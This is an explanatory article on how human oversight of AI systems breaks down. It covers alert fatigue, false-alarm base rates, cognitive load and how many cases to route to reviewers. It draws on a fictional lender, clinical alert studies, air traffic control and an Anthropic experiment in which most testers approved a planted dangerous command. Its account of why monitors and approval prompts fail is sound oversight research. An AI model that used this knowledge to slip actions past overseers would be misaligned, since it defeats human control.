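# Transparency and cognitive overload in AI oversight interfaces

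## What an oversight interface shows, and to whom

An oversight interface is the set of screens, messages and records that people use to watch, check, correct or contest what an AI system does. Examples include a screen showing a radiologist the regions an AI tool has marked in a head scan, a message that halts a programming assistant until its user agrees to delete a file, and a letter telling a bank customer that the bank's software has turned down her application.

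Designers of oversight interfaces usually aim for transparency, which means making a system's workings and decisions visible and understandable. If an interface shows too little, the system makes decisions that nobody knows about or can challenge. Readers stop reading, agree without reading, or come away sure of something false when an interface shows too much or presents information in a form few people can follow.

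The question has some urgency because lawmakers now rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) partly responds to such rules. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone is assigned to monitor a system and intervene when it creates a risk. It considers oversight effective if harms become rarer and less severe, so appointing someone and giving them a dashboard is not enough.

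In a fictional example, a lender's AI system refuses 10,000 loan applications a month, 200 of them wrongly. Loan officers check the refusals, each refused applicant hears about their own case, and an auditor occasionally examines how the system has been deciding.

### Three audiences

The loan officer is the overseer, the person who checks the system's decisions and steps in when needed. She has to find the wrong refusals and reverse them. Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for finding them: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. Suppose a payslip contradicts the income figure the system used. If the payslip is in a different database, the information is not available to her. If it is on page nine of the file, it is available, but she will probably miss it. If she sees the discrepancy but attributes it to rounding,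 she has detected the problem but misinterpreted it. To reverse the refusal, she then needs authority, skill and a practical way to do it in the time she has.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a related list by Sterz and colleagues. They hold that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own state (for example, she is not exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. Much of the work on AI explanations concerns knowledge. Faas and colleagues argue that designers have neglected motivation, and that a dull or hopeless checking task will wear it down.

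An applicant is the person affected by the decision and, unlike a loan officer, she sees only one case and has nothing to compare it to. She needs to know that a decision has been made, that software made it or helped to make it, which facts about her it relied on, and whom to contact if one of those facts is wrong. She does not need to supervise the system, but she is often the only person who knows immediately that a fact is wrong, so she can catch some errors better than any loan officer can.

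Auditors arrive later and look at many cases together, so they can find faults that no single case reveals, such as a system refusing one group of applicants more often than the group's finances would justify. Gaube and colleagues distinguish systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, from compliance oversight, such as a hospital officer who uses patient reports to order that a model be retrained. Both depend on records that people can add up and compare, and an auditor must also be able to find and reconstruct a single old decision.

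One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool is also its overseer when she corrects its report. Several people can also share one role. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found two designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the oversight to the other.

Some evidence suggests that current practice serves the audiences unequally. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who make or advise on policy. The groups largely agreed on what transparency is for, above all accuracy and privacy. But 28% of the users said current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of the builders and 49% of the policy group. These are opinions from a sample recruited online and through personal contacts, and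 chatbot users are in a different position from refused loan applicants. Still, the pattern fits the explanation Smith and colleagues favour, that builders have the most say over which transparency features exist and that those features suit builders.

### What is on the screen

An alert singles out one case or action for a person's attention. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a proposed display for a submarine technician monitoring a network of nearly a thousand devices. The display's alert queue lists both a detected rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) and a notice about outdated printer firmware. Some of the alerts result from how the system was installed, and the crew cannot clear them.

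An approval prompt alerts the user and pauses an AI agent (a system that carries out several steps on its own) until the user allows or refuses the next step, such as a command that would delete a folder. Users who see many of these prompts tend to stop looking closely at what they approve.

Explanations account for a particular output. Examples include "Refused because monthly debt payments exceed half of monthly income" and a chart that ranks the factors behind a credit score. Either may be easy to follow but wrong about what drove the result.

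A trace is a step-by-step account of an agent's reasoning and actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what it can include: reasoning in ordinary language, the tools the agent selected, the inputs it passed to them, its plans, its exchanges with other software modules and the content it produced. For an agent repairing a faulty program, the trace includes every file it opened, every test it ran and its running commentary. This material appears quickly, and parts of it can change or vanish while the user is still reading.

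An audit trail is a stored record from which someone can reconstruct a decision later. In the radiology example of Gaube and colleagues, oversight software records diagnoses so that a senior radiologist can review them. An audit trail may include a trace, but a useful one also records what people did, such as who saw an alert and who overrode the system. Conklin and colleagues' design would hide low-risk material from a busy operator, so they require it to keep everything it hides. Otherwise, nobody could check whether hiding the material was right.

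The last item is the notice of a decision, which the lender sends to the affected person as a refusal letter. The letter includes any reasons and appeal route that the lender chooses to give or the law requires.

The same fact can be much more useful in one of these forms than in another. The system's error rate for self-employed applicants is essential to the auditor and useful to the loan officer, who might read those files more slowly. An applicant whose income the system got wrong can do almost nothing with the error rate, because she needs to see the income figure the system used.

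### The limit on what people can take in

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. Working memory holds what someone is currently thinking about. Conklin and colleagues, citing Cowan (2001) and others, put its capacity at about four chunks when people can't rehearse the material. A chunk is whatever the person treats as one unit, so "salaried, ten years in the same job" might be one chunk for a loan officer and several for a newcomer. Conklin and colleagues also write that exceeding the limit makes thinking collapse instead of just slowing it, but they are summarizing earlier research and ran no experiment themselves.

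According to Mitchell and colleagues, a person approving an agent's actions must judge the current step as an expert would, anticipate side effects, follow the plan across many steps, move between sources, and remember the agent's goal, its current state and what it has already done. A good display can hold some of this information, but the person must still make the judgement that connects it.

In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' experiences and did not establish which approach catches the most errors, but they do show that people left to choose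 their own approach will often start by trying to check everything, even when they don't have enough time.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is something people do

How people interpret a system's output depends partly on trust, a word researchers long used for several different things. Lee and See distinguished these meanings in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as behaviour. They link the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit.

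Workload, time and a person's confidence in her own ability also affect the later links of that chain. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Conversely, a loan officer who thinks poorly of the system may confirm its refusals all afternoon because she has no time to do anything else, so her clicks are not evidence that she trusts it.

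Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They also describe trust by its resolution, meaning how finely it follows differences in capability, and its specificity, meaning whether it attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. Suppose the lender's system handles salaried applicants well but misreads the irregular incomes of the self-employed. An officer who trusts it moderately on every file may be right on average, but she will waste effort on the salaried files and let mistaken refusals of self-employed applicants through. She needs high trust for the salaried files and low trust for the self-employed ones.

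People can rarely observe the system itself, so their trust depends heavily on the display and can rest on bad reasons. Lee and See report that pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures. In a different experiment, the brightness of each source of information showed how reliable it was, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. Both designs changed what people relied on, but only the brightness indicated reliability. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is therefore to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

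The usual terms for problems in how people use automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying too much on automation, as when the loan officer lets a wrong refusal stand because the system produced it. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that many false alarms occur because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event it detects is. Abuse is automating a function without due regard for the effects on people, so that they are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

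### Why watching makes people worse at stepping in

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks, examines the job left to the operator after automation. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gives several reasons to expect this to go badly.

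Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching may no longer be proficient. Knowledge of the process, which people build by acting and seeing what happens, fades in the same way. An operator in active control also keeps a mental picture of the current situation, made up more of predictions and half-finished decisions than of raw readings. Bainbridge notes that operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. Somebody called in suddenly by an alarm does not have it. Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, she also writes that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms are the obvious remedy, but too many flashing lights confuse people. Making operators keep a log fails too, since they can write down numbers without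 noticing what they are.

If the lender installed the system because it judges credit risk better than its officers do, an officer has no clear basis for deciding that a particular refusal is wrong. Bainbridge raised this problem, and thought that a human monitor could judge at most whether a computer's decisions seem acceptable at some more general level.

Later experiments partly support this. In the studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation detected almost all of its failures, more than the half-hour limit would suggest. Detection suffered when they had other tasks as well and the automation was highly reliable. It also suffered with experienced pilots and rare faults. In one flight simulation, handing the monitored task back to the person for ten minutes substantially improved detection afterwards. Combining reliable automation with a busy overseer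 is therefore dangerous, and this is the normal arrangement for AI agents, whose users are trying to do their own work while supervising.

Loan officers face milder time pressure than boiler operators or pilots, since they can reverse a refusal the next day. But the problem of fading skill seems to apply fully to lending. An officer who no longer assesses applications from scratch will slowly lose the sense of what a good one looks like. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about AI agents in a position paper, citing studies in which sustained use of AI weakened critical thinking and vigilance, though they describe some of this evidence as early.

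### Three ways to fail

An overloaded overseer can come to distrust the system and ignore it, which is a form of disuse. The submarine technician sees so many meaningless alerts that he comes to regard the display as noise. Conklin and colleagues call this inference rational given his experience, but disastrous when a real intrusion appears.

She can also approve everything, which Conklin and colleagues describe as the other way people under chronic overload stop reasoning for themselves. This only takes a queue that grows faster than anyone can read, whatever her attitude to the system.

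Information that is supposed to expose an AI system's error can instead make an overseer more confident in the wrong answer. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which charts meant to explain a model often gave even data scientists a false sense of security. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also cites research in which information from AI systems confused some users and misled others.

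Overloaded people may ignore the system, approve without reading, or become overconfident, and only the first is a loss of trust. A designer who treats overload in general as a trust problem may try to make the system look more credible. This may win back some of the people who ignore it, but it doesn't help those who approve without reading, and it makes overconfident people more overconfident.

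At the lender, all three failures leave a wrong refusal in place. The monthly count of reversed refusals would not show whether officers had dismissed the alerts, clicked through them, or believed a persuasive explanation. A refused applicant might notice the mistake if someone told her there had been a decision and what it was based on.

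## Why people stop reading frequent alerts

Suppose the lender wants its loan officers to find the 200 wrong refusals among each month's 10,000. It installs a rule that alerts an officer whenever a case shows a warning sign, such as an income figure that differs from the payslip. At first the officers read every alert carefully, but a few months later they close most of them within seconds. This decline in attention is usually called alert fatigue. It happens as alerts become more numerous or repetitive, or as a larger share of them are false alarms (alerts about cases in which nothing is wrong).

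Tiredness is only part of alert fatigue. An officer may stop reading alerts because she has learned, correctly, that most of them are false, because she has seen the same message so often that she no longer takes it in, or because she gets more alerts than she has time to read. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

### When errors are rare, most alerts are false

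Suppose the rule is fairly good and flags 90% of the wrong refusals and only 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 180 of the 200 wrong refusals and 980 of the 9,800 correct ones. The officers receive 1,160 alerts, and only 15.5% of them are for wrong refusals. The rest are false alarms, even though the rule classifies 90% of all refusals correctly.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula for the share of alerts that are real:

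P(wrong | alert) = P(alert | wrong) × P(wrong) / [P(alert | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(alert | correct) × P(correct)]

Here P(wrong) is the share of all refusals that are wrong, and P(alert | wrong) is the chance that the rule flags a refusal if it is wrong. With the lender's numbers:

P(wrong | alert) = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

The result is low because correct refusals are much more common than wrong ones. Before any alert, the odds that a refusal is wrong are 1 to 49. The rule flags wrong refusals at nine times the rate of correct ones, so an alert raises those odds ninefold, to 9 to 49. For most alerts to be real, the rule would have to flag wrong refusals at more than 49 times the rate of correct ones. If it still caught 90% of wrong refusals, it would have to flag fewer than 2% of correct ones.

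Improving the lending system lowers the share of alerts that are real. If the lender halves its wrong refusals to 100 a month, the same rule raises 90 real alerts and 990 false ones, so only 8.3% are real. With ten wrong refusals a month, the share would be below 1%. The extreme case is an approval prompt before every action an AI agent takes. Because the prompt appears whether or not the action is dangerous, its appearance carries no information, and the share of prompts that matter is the same as the share of actions that are dangerous.

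So an officer can reasonably treat an alert as probably false, but not ignore it, because the flagged files are still by far the best place to look for wrong refusals. Of the flagged refusals, 15.5% are wrong, compared with 20 of the 8,840 refusals without an alert, or about one in 440.

People may well act on alerts about as often as alerts turn out to be real. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, suggest that it may explain how often clinicians respond to warnings. It works badly unless something in the alerts helps people choose which ones to read. An officer who opens 15.5% of the alerts at random will open 180 alerts and find about 28 of the 180 wrong refusals that the rule flagged. The lender could also make the rule stricter, but the rule would then miss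 more wrong refusals.

### Repetition and the length of the working day

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Unlike discounting, it doesn't involve a judgement about the alerts, and it can happen even when they are accurate. An officer who has dismissed the same yellow "income discrepancy" box forty times since the morning may close the next one before reading the applicant's name. A more accurate rule would help an officer who discounts alerts because they are mostly false, but it would help a habituated officer less, since accurate alerts can look identical too. Ancker and colleagues point out that a designer facing habituation would retire old alerts or change how they look.

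Even an attentive officer may not have time to check every alert. Suppose she spends two hours a day on alerts, 21 days a month. She has 2,520 minutes for 1,160 alerts, or a little over two minutes each. If a proper comparison of the application with the payslip takes ten minutes, she can do it for 252 alerts and must skim or skip the other 908. If she chose the 252 at random, she would find about 39 wrong refusals and leave more than three-quarters of the flagged errors uncorrected.

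The causes also reinforce each other. An officer who skims the alerts catches fewer real errors, so the alerts seem even less reliable than they are, and she appears to have a reason to skim faster.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on approval prompts. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, and in manual mode it asks permission before it runs commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the wording on the screen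 had changed.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

That fall is consistent with alert fatigue. Testers who met the command late in a session were less than a third as likely to stop it as those who met it early. But about 83% of the testers who met it early also let it through, before the session had much chance to wear them down, so fatigue within the session can't account for most of the failures. Perhaps the testers brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their own work, assumed that nothing in a test environment could hurt them, or did not know enough to see the danger.

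The fall may also have causes other than habituation. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a tester who starts with no idea how often these prompts conceal something dangerous should estimate the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless ones. That is one in seven after five harmless prompts and one in 52 after 50. By then she would have reason to read less closely even if her attention hadn't faded. The mix of testers may also have changed. If those who got through more than 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of seeing more prompts.

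Anthropic, which commissioned the study, was also arguing for its own product. The post announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts by default, and it compares the testers' 13.6% with the 89% of the same commands that the automated check blocked. A low human score helps that case. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found it easy to believe that people who must click "OK" every few steps do not keep an agent safe, but he was judging from experience and offered no second measurement.

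The testers were not working on their own projects either. They were paid to take part and had no files to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer whose own database is at risk. But a developer doing real work is concentrating on her own problem, so she may pay less attention to prompts that interrupt her. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so 13.6% is a weak guide to how often people catch dangerous commands in ordinary use.

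Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. But the company concedes that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who never made a mistake would still approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts.

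The comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users of the same product reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes an aim that a user can compare with what she wanted, whereas she may have to reconstruct the purpose of a single command. Still, people can reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, and there is little to dislike about a command that lists the files in a folder. The 39% shows that users engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step inside one.

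Many users have turned off prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of nursing research, reports similar behavior in some hospitals, where staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms from wearable monitors after earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Approval and response rates then leave out the cases that people no longer see.

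### Reminders in primary care

Medicine has a longer record of the problem. Clinical software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, such as drugs that interact, and reminds them of recommended care, such as an overdue vaccine. Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, from 2010 to mid-2013, to test two explanations of why clinicians dismiss alerts. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts. If the cause is desensitization, their word for habituation, acceptance of a new reminder should peak early and then decline.

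The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. These reductions are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit and just under 10% with two more.

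However, the study compared clinicians who happened to receive different numbers of reminders, rather than assigning some to receive more. Patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and also leave clinicians less time to act on them. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many conditions the patients had, but one result suggests that the adjustment was incomplete. Clinicians accepted reminders at nearly twice the rate for each additional drug alert they received per visit. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference, such as how many medicines patients take, explains this. If so, another unmeasured difference could have inflated the 30% figure.

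They found no sign of habituation. Of the six new reminders with enough data to follow over time, only one showed an early peak followed by a drop. It reminded clinicians to give flu vaccines to patients over 65, and they probably accepted it less often late in the season because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and these clinicians were receiving thousands of alerts a year before the new ones appeared. If they had already habituated to the format, a new reminder in that format would have seemed barely novel even at first.

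Other evidence is mixed on whether people respond less to alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 60% of these warnings in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024. There were only 2,361 warnings in those five years, each tied to a fact about the particular patient. People may habituate to frequent, generic alerts and much less to rare, specific ones, but these studies did not compare the two kinds directly.

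Ancker and colleagues found that neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits predicted acceptance, and they conclude that workload in itself had no effect. But annual totals don't measure time pressure. A doctor who works two days a week sees fewer patients a year without having any longer for each. The number of reminders per visit did predict acceptance, and it comes closer to the lender's problem of too many alerts in a fixed day, because extra reminders usually have to share the same appointment.

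Clinicians dismissed 99.9% of repeated drug alerts for the same patient when they had dismissed the first one, and 58.4% when they had accepted it. The higher rate may mean that they had stopped reading the alerts, but they may equally have decided the first time that it was safe for the patient to take the two drugs together, and had no reason to change their minds.

### Justified overrides and missed warnings

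Clinical researchers use the term "override" for when a doctor dismisses an alert and carries on with the order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) is the newest review of override rates and covers 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. It is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. The pooled override rate is 79.8%, and individual studies range from 55.4% to 95.7%.

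An override rate combines justified dismissals with missed warnings, and only the missed warnings are failures of oversight. A loan officer who investigated every alert perfectly would still dismiss the 84.5% that are false alarms. An override rate of 80% therefore does not prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. To separate justified dismissals from missed warnings, someone has to check the patient's chart and judge whether the doctor was right.

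Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies that reported overrides and the reasons for them. The share that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The figures from one of the intensive-care studies they include show how little the override rate reveals:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
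|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Risk to older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Doctors overrode the kidney and dose alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the kidney alerts and wrong more often than not about the dose alerts. They rarely overrode the alerts about older patients, but when they did, the reviewers usually disagreed. A hospital that switched off the alerts with the highest override rates would treat the kidney and dose alerts alike.

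Missed warnings can do harm. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers in the same intensive-care study found 16.5 possible or definite drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Such harm may still be rare overall. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a US health agency's summary of an earlier study, describes more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The great majority of the overrides were clinically appropriate, and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events from the sample.

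The evidence from primary care looks less reassuring. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of conditions such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, even though the practices had already tried to remove clinically unimportant alerts. However, the sample came from the heaviest overriders, who may be worse than their colleagues at judging which alerts to dismiss.

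None of this shows that *fatigue* caused the missed warnings. The best hint comes from another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, in which expert reviewers identified inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction warnings. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that had arrived at the same time. This finding is more useful than override rates because it links the clutter to mistakes, not just to dismissals.

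Most research on alert fatigue has not measured it this way. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

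Ray and colleagues explain why the distinction affects what a hospital should do. If doctors override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible cause, and fewer, more specific alerts may help. If they wrongly override one type, they may be misjudging the danger it warns about. Stating that danger more clearly would then help more, and cutting back the alerts could remove warnings that patients need. Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. They say this definition still needs testing.

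Anthropic's experiment comes close to that definition because it measured a fall in correct responses, from 17% to 5%. The planted command was dangerous, so every approval was a mistake. The experiment differs from the definition in that its early and late figures come from different people.

Asking people whether they feel fatigued is not a reliable way to find out whether they still read alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said the record system's alerts were too ineffective to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Someone who has given up on the alerts may report less fatigue than a colleague who still tries to read them.

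### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

According to the "cry wolf" account, people who have heard many false alarms will ignore a true one or respond to it late. This is a stronger claim than saying they respond to fewer alerts overall, which a competent person *should* do if more of the alerts are false.

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert comes, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal when no alert comes. This is a narrower sense of reliance than Lee and See's. In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are real, and reliance on the share of cases without an alert that are really fine. For the lender, those shares are 15.5% and 99.8%. False alarms weaken compliance, and missed problems weaken reliance.

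Laboratory simulations only partly support this. Misses do seem to affect mainly reliance, because people keep checking for themselves and do worse on their other tasks. False alarms reduce compliance, but in some experiments they also reduce reliance, perhaps because people stopped trusting the whole system. In one simulation with 32 students, false alarms hurt overall performance more than misses did. In experiments with simulated drones, the effects of misses and false alarms were more independent.

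Participants in a simulator can usually find out when the system has missed something, but a loan officer mostly can't. The 20 wrong refusals that her rule fails to flag are among 8,840 files that nobody opens, while each of the 980 false alarms takes up some of her time. She will therefore learn to doubt the alerts and, with very little evidence, to trust their absence.

The best-known field test found almost no cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar tracks and controllers' actions around 495 alerts that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with a range from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers in those centres responded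 more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The same group's *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) reaches the same conclusion from 497 alerts at five facilities, but the two datasets are so similar that the papers are probably one piece of evidence.

This is good evidence against a general law that false alarms make people ignore true ones. Controllers may escape the effect because they are already watching the traffic, so an alert usually concerns something they have in mind, and they can tell at a glance whether it is right. Bainbridge thought operators lose this kind of mental picture when they only monitor a machine. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualize, controllers depended more on the alerting system yet complied with it less. Watching the traffic seems to have protected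 them less in those cases.

The finding also comes from a limited range of false-alarm rates, and other air traffic systems have rates well outside it. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings at en route centres were nuisances. They inferred this partly from how often controllers responded, so their figures can't also show whether controllers ignored alerts that mattered. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and classified 313 as false, so a controller there could work for months without seeing a true one.

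The lender's officers differ from Wickens's controllers on both counts. False alerts make up 84.5% of the officers' total, and the officers usually have not looked at the file before the alert arrives.

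## How many cases to send to a person

Each alert an officer reads leaves her less time for the others, so a rule that flags more of the lender's wrong refusals can lead to fewer corrections. Officers have limited attention, so the lender must decide how many cases to send them and which ones.

### More cases, or more minutes for each

Suppose the lender sets aside 200 hours a month for checking refusals, which requires nearly five officers each spending two hours a day on it. The rule described earlier flags 90% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones, which produces 1,160 alerts. A stricter rule that flags 70% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones produces 336 alerts, of which 140 (41.7%) are real and 196 are false.

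Officers have about 10 minutes for each alert with the longer list and about 36 with the shorter one. Ten minutes is enough to compare an application with a payslip, but many errors take longer to find. An officer might need to read two years of a self-employed applicant's accounts or phone an employer. Suppose hurried officers catch 40% of the errors put before them and careful officers catch 90%.

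| | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 1,160 | 336 |
| Wrong refusals among them | 180 | 140 |
| Minutes per alert | 10 | 36 |
| Share of those errors that officers catch | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 72 | 126 |

The stricter rule flags 40 fewer wrong refusals, yet officers correct 54 more.

These catch rates are invented, so the lender should check how far off they could be before the answer changes. If careful officers catch 90% of the errors on the shorter list, they correct 126. The longer list contains 180 errors, so it corrects more only if hurried officers catch over 70% of them. But if having 36 minutes raised officers' catch rate only to 50%, they would correct 70 errors from the shorter list, while hurried officers would correct 72 from the longer one. A shorter list therefore helps only if officers use the extra time to find errors they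 would otherwise miss. It also leaves 60 wrong refusals a month that no officer sees, up from 20.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, expresses the budget as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time one proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. If a proper review of a refusal takes 35 minutes, the 336 alerts would take 196 hours, which is within the lender's available reviewer time. The 1,160 alerts would take 677 hours, which exceeds it. Officers will probably shorten each review rather than leave hundreds of files unopened, so the shortage won't show up as a backlog.

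*Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when a promotion gives patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An examiner who has found no reason to reject an application tends to grant it. The equivalent for a hurried loan officer is to let the refusal stand.

The lender could also try to reduce the time each review takes. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that suggests which background information to look at for a given network security alert. Thirteen people without security experience checked alerts 24% faster with it and classified them 21.1% more accurately. If the lender's officers spent 24% less time on each file, they could review almost a third more files in the same hours. But experienced officers may save less time than novices, because they may already know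 where to look.

### Which cases to send

A rule like the lender's usually gives each refusal a score and flags the ones above a cut-off. If the stricter rule is the original one with a higher cut-off, the longer list contains the same 336 refusals plus 824 others. Only 40 of those 824 refusals are wrong, or about one in 21. The lender could give each of the 336 half an hour and use the remaining 32 hours for a two-minute look at each of the others. This would help only if officers can spot a wrong refusal in two minutes.

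How much review the lender needs depends on how well the score separates wrong decisions from correct ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of hospital records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer. The researchers then looked for a confidence cut-off below which a clinician would review the answer, so that the agent and clinician together would be right at least 76% of the time.

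GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting the target required a clinician to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5 tended to be less confident when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and meeting the target required a clinician to review all of its audits.

No clinicians took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time and calculated how far that figure could fall before each cut-off failed. The limit was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. An organization that copies a cut-off without measuring its own reviewers could easily miss its target.

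The lender should also consider how much harm a mistake would do. A reasonable way to rank the files is:

harm avoided per minute = P(wrong) × harm if wrong × P(officer catches it) / minutes needed

Suppose a mortgage refusal has a 10% chance of being wrong and an overdraft refusal has a 40% chance, but a wrong mortgage refusal does ten times as much harm. If both take equally long to check and their errors are equally easy to catch, reviewing the mortgage file avoids, on average, two and a half times as much harm as reviewing the overdraft file. So the lender shouldn't simply maximize the share of flagged decisions that turn out to be wrong, because it could do that by flagging mostly small mistakes.

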